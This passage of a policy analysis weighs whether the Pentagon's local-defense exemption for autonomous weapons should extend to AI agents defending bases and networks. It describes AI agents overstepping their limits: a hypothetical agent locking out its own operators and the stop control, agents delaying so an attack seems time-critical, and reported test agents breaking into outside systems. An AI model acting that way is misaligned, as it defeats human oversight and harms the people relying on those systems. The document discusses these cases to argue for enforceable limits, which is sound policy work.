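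A Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September treats AI-written code as unverified and requires a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to security- or safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. NSPM-11 has no similar requirement for the actions an agent takes once it is running.

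## The case for and against extending the exemption to AI agents

An AI agent can already work inside an exempt weapon, because the local-defense exemption sets no condition about software. Extending the exemption could mean letting a base-defense agent do more than the present wording allows, such as striking distant launchers. It could also mean using the exemption's reasoning to justify standing authority for agents in network defense, which the directive doesn't cover. Standing authority is advance permission to act whenever stated conditions are met.

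Both versions depend on an argument by analogy:

1. Some attacks are too fast or too large for people to approve each response.
2. The directive lets supervised weapons answer such attacks automatically, without senior review.
3. AI agents that defend bases and networks face attacks of the same kind.
4. Commanders should therefore be able to give those agents standing authority on the same terms.

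This argument is a reconstruction. Officials and commentators defend parts of it, mostly as it applies to networks, but they base their case on the speed of attacks rather than on the exemption.

### Who argues something close to it

A commentary from AFCEA goes furthest, arguing that defenders should stop requiring a person to approve steps such as isolating a compromised server. It says that most of the centers where staff watch networks for attacks require this approval, and it calls a 20-minute wait "an eternity" against an autonomous attacker.

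The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* argues more narrowly that people should keep making most defense decisions, with autonomy only where attackers are becoming much faster than defenders. It also warns that adversaries may remove people from their own decision-making whatever the United States does. A paper from INSS, a research institute at the Pentagon's National Defense University, favors command systems that exercise "human authority at machine speed". In practice, that would require people to decide beforehand what the machine may do.

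Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* reports that after an exercise with 14 technology companies, Army officials were also considering more autonomy for AI agents, especially in wartime. They plan a "risk continuum" policy, under which the degree of human involvement might vary with the situation. Developments Today's *The Army is testing how far autonomous cyber defense should go* notes that the Army hasn't yet decided how much freedom to give the agents.

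AI agents are a real threat to networks. The evidence here shows that they are skilled and can automate most of an attack, but it doesn't measure how often an attack moves too fast for a person who is ready to respond. Just Security reports that Irregular, an AI security research firm, saw leading models' success rate on expert-level hacking challenges rise from almost zero in mid-2025 to 60% by late fall that year. By then, hackers had also used an agent to automate most of a real operation. Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who leads the defense of the Pentagon's networks, called the ways an adversary could use such agents "mind-boggling", according to DefenseScoop's *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in 'potential peril'*.

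Suppose an attacker's agent starts on one computer and doubles the number it controls every four minutes. After a 20-minute wait for approval, it controls 32. If an operator on duty could approve the response in two minutes, the agent would control only one or two. AFCEA's figure therefore supports faster approval as much as it supports removing the approval step. The delay may come from the procedure rather than the attack, as with a base that is slow to coordinate its drone defenses. The case for automatic action is stronger when hundreds of alerts arrive at once, because no procedure lets a small staff judge them all in time.

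The analogy is also incomplete, because an exemption from senior review is not permission to fire. Speed was only part of the reason for the exemption, and an AI agent may need to act as fast as a missile defense system without being as trustworthy.

Supporters can answer that agents will build up a record too. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, a paper on policy for network-defense agents, notes that safety requirements, human oversight and predefined rules still tightly constrain most systems now in use. A few years of good results with those systems would support giving them permanent authority, but would be much weaker evidence for giving it to an agent with fewer constraints.

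### An agent chooses its means

An automatic gun can search, track, aim and fire. It may pick the wrong target, but testers know beforehand what kinds of action it can take. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* distinguishes traditional automation, which carries out actions that people have already approved, from an agent, which assesses the situation and chooses among several permitted responses.

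An agent with ten tools and a five-step plan has 100,000 possible tool sequences, even before it chooses which computers to act on. The obvious reply is to limit its tools with a permission list. Allowing only three would leave 243 sequences, which testers could examine one by one.

An agent can take only permitted actions and still produce a result that nobody would have permitted. Suppose an agent may suspend accounts and block connections. It suspects that someone has stolen an administrator's password, so it suspends every administrator's account and blocks remote access to the network. Both actions are permitted, but together they lock out the people who were supposed to be able to stop the agent. The list of permitted actions therefore also has to name things the agent may never interfere with, starting with its operators' access and the stop control.

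The list also needs a means of enforcement. The Modern War Institute at West Point objects that Directive 3000.09 requires human judgment but provides no mechanism to ensure it. Once a system has a tool that lets it act, nothing guarantees that anyone exercises judgment before the action is complete. An instruction not to fire at crewed aircraft works only if the agent follows it. A launcher whose controller rejects orders to fire at crewed aircraft is safer, provided the agent can't change the controller.

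OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that agents they were testing for hacking skill had broken into outside organizations' systems. The companies had told those agents to hack something, so the incidents don't show how often a defensive agent would exceed its authority, but they are a good reason not to rely on instructions alone.

In a RealClearDefense essay, Sue Ghosh Stricklett asks what should happen when an agent's chosen solution requires permission that no one has granted. She worries that under competitive pressure, decisions about what machines may do will become "assumptions rather than deliberate grants of authority". The Department of Defense already requires a weapon that can't stay within its limits to break off or ask an operator, and the same rule would suit an agent that reaches the end of its permissions. Letting the agent continue without permission would give it more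 freedom than the exemption gives a gun. But in a very fast attack there would be no time to ask, so the agent would have to stop, and some attacks would succeed that a freer agent might have prevented.

### "Materiel" and "local" on a network

Limiting a gun to "materiel" targets protects people because it restricts the gun to objects. On a network, an agent acts on computers, programs and accounts, so the same limit would exclude almost nothing, and people could still get hurt. Hackers often attack through computers they have hijacked, so the machine that seems to be attacking a base may belong to a clinic. Blocking its traffic does the clinic little harm, but breaking in and wiping it could endanger patients. The limit would exclude neither response, because both target an object.

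The case for exempting an agent depends on whose system it changes, which can also serve as the test for "local". Physical distance is not a useful test, since a base's data may sit on a server in another state. A commander could instead confine the agent to systems that the base controls. Blocking an attack on those systems resembles interception, but going after the attacker's own computer resembles return fire, which the exemption has never covered.

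No standard boundary exists for the exemption to adopt. CSET's *Summary of Autonomous Cyber Defense* notes that experts differ over which tasks cyber defense agents should perform and within what operational boundaries. An agent confined to one network can also affect operations elsewhere. If it isolates the server that schedules a base's fuel deliveries, it may ground aircraft at another base.

A network version of the exemption might allow an agent to take listed actions, on systems its commander controls, to stop an attack already under way that is too fast or too large for the available operators to handle. That would cover both of AFCEA's examples, isolating a compromised server and canceling a digital key that lets one program use another. It wouldn't cover deleting files on an enemy's computer or searching foreign networks for possible future attackers.

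### Effects that spread before a veto

A gun that fires at the wrong aircraft does terrible damage in one place, while an AI agent can repeat a mistake across a whole network. If the agent sends a faulty blocking rule to 50 computers a second and the operator needs a minute to notice and stop it, 3,000 computers lose their connection. If software outside the agent limits it to five computers a minute, the same mistake disconnects five.

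The speed limit slows the defense too, but an agent with standing authority can still win under a strict limit because it starts early. In the earlier example, the number of computers under the attacker's control grows by about 19% a minute, so an agent that can isolate five a minute gains on the attacker only while the attacker holds fewer than about 26. If the agent starts at once, it wins easily, but if it has to wait 20 minutes for approval, the attacker already holds 32 and the agent falls further behind.

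An agent's mistakes on a network can also be easier to undo than an automatic gun's. An operator can reconnect a computer that an agent isolated by mistake, but can't bring back an aircraft that a gun shot down. Suppose an agent isolates a suspicious server immediately and a person reviews the decision 20 minutes later. If the agent was wrong, the server was offline for 20 minutes. Under the present procedure, the server stays connected until the review, so a real attacker has those 20 minutes to act. The case for standing authority is therefore stronger for small, reversible network actions than for an automatic gun.

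An action that looks reversible may have effects that can't be undone. An operator can reconnect an air-defense radar in seconds, but if the agent disconnected it during a raid, the missiles may already have landed. Officials would have to judge each action by what could happen before someone reversed it. They could let minor actions lapse automatically, so that a blocked connection reopened after half an hour unless a person renewed the block. But reopening the connection would be unwise if an attacker had taken over the server.

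Enemies will also try to trigger the agent. An attacker who knows that it isolates suspicious computers can make an important one look suspicious. In his June letter, Gallego warned that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded weapons to cause friendly fire or civilian harm, and that the United States could lose access to allied bases and airspace as a result. He asked about AI targeting recommendations as well as weapons. His concern also applies to the Army's risk continuum. If agents gain authority as the threat rises, an enemy could fake a large attack to loosen the controls and then exploit what the agents do. An hourly limit on the extra authority would reduce the damage unless the enemy needs only a few minutes.

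### One base, four upgrades

Physical weapons raise the same problems, and ordinary upgrades could introduce them gradually. In a hypothetical case, a gun and short-range missiles protect an airfield by automatically stopping rockets and massed drones. The software follows fixed rules, an operator can intervene, and the service has recorded the system as exempt. The service then makes four upgrades, each building on the last.

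| Upgrade | What comes under strain | New senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| A trained network recognizes targets | No term in the exemption, but the assumption that the weapon is familiar | No |
| An agent assigns interceptors | "Operator-supervised" | No, if an operator can still stop engagements in time |
| An agent sends interceptor drones up to 40 km forward | "Local" and "time-critical" | Uncertain, but yes if the drones are meant to hunt |
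| An agent strikes launchers | "Intercept" and "local" | Yes, if the agent selects the launchers |

An upgrade that improves target recognition can also increase mistaken identifications. Suppose the old software missed ten drones in every 100 and mistook one passing light aircraft in 10,000 for a drone. The new network misses only two drones in 100 but mistakes three aircraft in 10,000. If 40 light aircraft pass each day and the automatic mode is always on, the expected number of mistaken identifications rises from about 1.5 a year to 4.4. The service could accurately report that the system now misses far fewer drones. Testers should find the increase in mistakes, but only if they include enough light aircraft in the tests. Senior officials don't have to review the upgrade, because the system's purpose is unchanged.

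The agent that assigns interceptors makes a different kind of decision, because it chooses which places get less protection. Suppose 30 drones attack and the base has 20 interceptors. An agent told to keep aircraft flying might use them to protect the runway and the fuel tanks, and leave the drones heading for a barracks to the gun. A commander might make the same choice, but a person should make it, for example by ranking the places to defend before the attack. The operator's veto also becomes harder to use. Stopping a gun has a predictable result, but if the operator vetoes one interceptor, the agent may reassign the other 19 in ways the operator can't easily foresee. The upgrade still doesn't need senior review if the weapon remains operator-supervised, and the military service itself decides whether it does.

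Sending drones forward also creates a problem because the agent, unlike a gun, can change how much time its operator has. In the earlier example, a slow attack drone 40 km away leaves the defenders about 13 minutes, which is plenty of time to ask a person if the agent sends an interceptor early. If it waits until there is too little time to ask, the attack looks time-critical because of the agent's own delay. The fair test is therefore how much time people would have had if the agent had asked as soon as it could.

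On that test, few attacks would justify automatic fire so far out. An operator who needs 10 seconds for each drone could make 78 decisions in 13 minutes, though tracking and the interceptors' flight would use some of that time. A raid of 30 slow drones that would overwhelm an operator at close range is manageable at 40 km. The service could keep the exemption by having the agent act alone only when there is no time to ask for approval. The service would also need a reliable link for stopping drones far from the base.

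The fourth upgrade may need no new hardware. If the interceptor drones can also hit a parked vehicle, someone only has to add "launcher" to the agent's list of targets. This change requires the senior review because there is nothing to intercept until the launcher fires. But the review will happen only if someone recognizes that a short edit has changed the weapon's purpose.

The result is less clear if a person selects each launcher while the system keeps intercepting drones by itself. If two separate weapons did these jobs, both would be exempt. But the Department of Defense exempts a semi-autonomous weapon only if it has no autonomous mode, and this system has one. The directive doesn't explain how to treat a weapon that combines two exempt uses. Sending the system to review would be cautious, though a program office could reasonably argue that neither use requires review.

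If the review does take place, the three officials will see the trained network and the agent for the first time, after troops may have relied on both for years. They could still refuse to approve the strikes on launchers, but they would find it hard to question the rest of the system. If they had reviewed the original system, the new algorithms and the forward mission could each have triggered another review earlier. Instead, the directive requires their approval only when the purpose changes, two upgrades after the agent began making decisions.

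### Whether exemptions tend to widen

The 2023 rewrite of the directive is the best evidence that exemptions widen. For AI agents, its new exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles matters more than its language on networked defense. The argument for exempting agents starts from attacks too fast for people to respond to, but the drafters exempted these weapons without requiring attacks of that speed.

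Pressure to widen the exemption has grown since then. Officials who wanted this could cite the White House's call for rapid deployment and Hegseth's November memo, in which, Vincent reports, he called small uncrewed systems "the defining threat of our time".

There is also evidence of restraint. The rewrite kept the local-defense exemption's conditions on purpose and kind of attack, and most autonomous weapons meant for attack still need the senior review. Even the new targeting doctrine, which foresees AI starting actions, has an appendix warning that "automation is not a replacement for human thinking", NDTV reports.

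The directive has been rewritten only once in a decade, which is too little to establish a trend. That rewrite expanded the exemption to cover defending more kinds of things from more places, but nothing in it suggested that unreviewed attacks would follow.

For agents, however, the exemption's wording may matter less than the upgrades. The first two changes at the airfield need no new exemption. The services don't publish their exemption decisions, so outsiders can't tell whether similar changes have already happened.

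### Proposals for a bounded exemption

Several existing rules could serve as models for tighter limits, although officials and researchers designed most of them for other purposes.

The White House memorandum that ordered the directive's update offers a model for expiry dates. It directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate its AI policy, but allows limited exceptions of up to a year. The head of the agency must personally report each exception in writing to two presidential assistants within 30 days. Directive 3000.09 sets no such limits on its exemptions, so an agency may need to justify keeping a software supplier more often than a service must justify keeping an automatic weapon exempt. The interim approvals in the counter-drone memo can also have time limits, ExecutiveGov reports, but their purpose is to get systems to troops before the paperwork is finished.

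An exemption for a weapon with an AI agent could lapse after a year, or sooner if engineers replaced the underlying model. The weapon should then require approval for each shot rather than shut down, since an attack might come the next day. If the services fielded 200 such weapons, someone would have to examine about four renewals a week, and busy reviewers might soon approve them without much thought.

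Publishing counts would take less work. Each service could publish how many weapons it had exempted and how many of those contained agents with standing authority. Congress could receive classified figures on how often the agents acted and how often operators stopped them. The number of stops would need careful interpretation, because an operator who never intervenes may have a reliable agent or may not be paying attention. Counts would show whether use of the exemption was growing but wouldn't stop a badly designed weapon.

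A stronger proposal is to require senior review of any goal-directed component, meaning software that receives an objective and works out its own steps. Read broadly, that definition could include a homing missile, which adjusts its own course to reach a target, and the exemption would then no longer cover many of the weapons it was written for. It would be better to require review when the software can combine its tools in ways its designers haven't listed and tested. A program office could then avoid the review by making the agent simpler, which would often be a good result.

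A CSET proposal on security approvals for military software offers another approach. One official's approval would let a whole service use a product, but a "no list" would exclude high-risk systems such as nuclear command and control, next-generation fighters and nuclear submarines. Testers would also keep attacking the AI to find weaknesses. CSET rejects the Defense Innovation Board's suggestion to skip compliance checks before authorization because a financial penalty can't undo the loss of sensitive data, an argument that applies even more strongly to a weapon that kills someone.

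A list of things an AI agent may not act on could include people, launchers that haven't fired, networks outside the commander's control and the agent's own permissions, but it would fail against dangers that nobody thought to include. A list of permitted actions fails more safely because the agent can't do anything the drafters forgot, though a forgotten action may be the one needed to save the base.

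Any of these limits would work better with good records. The Pentagon's September instruction on AI-assisted programming requires teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software, according to MeriTalk. A similar record for the AI inside an exempt weapon would give inspectors a baseline for seeing when an upgrade had changed how it makes decisions. INSS's *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* proposes work for the next update of the directive, including a common vocabulary and "enforceable human authority". Officials would need the vocabulary to agree on what counts as an agent, and the authority to make the limits binding.

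At the airfield, a one-year expiry would require an official to review the new target-recognition software, but perhaps only after months of use. A list of prohibitions would block the edit that added launchers to the agent's targets. Only the review of goal-directed components would require senior approval before the agent began assigning interceptors. That review would delay the upgrade, possibly by months, and the base would have to rely on its existing software in the meantime.
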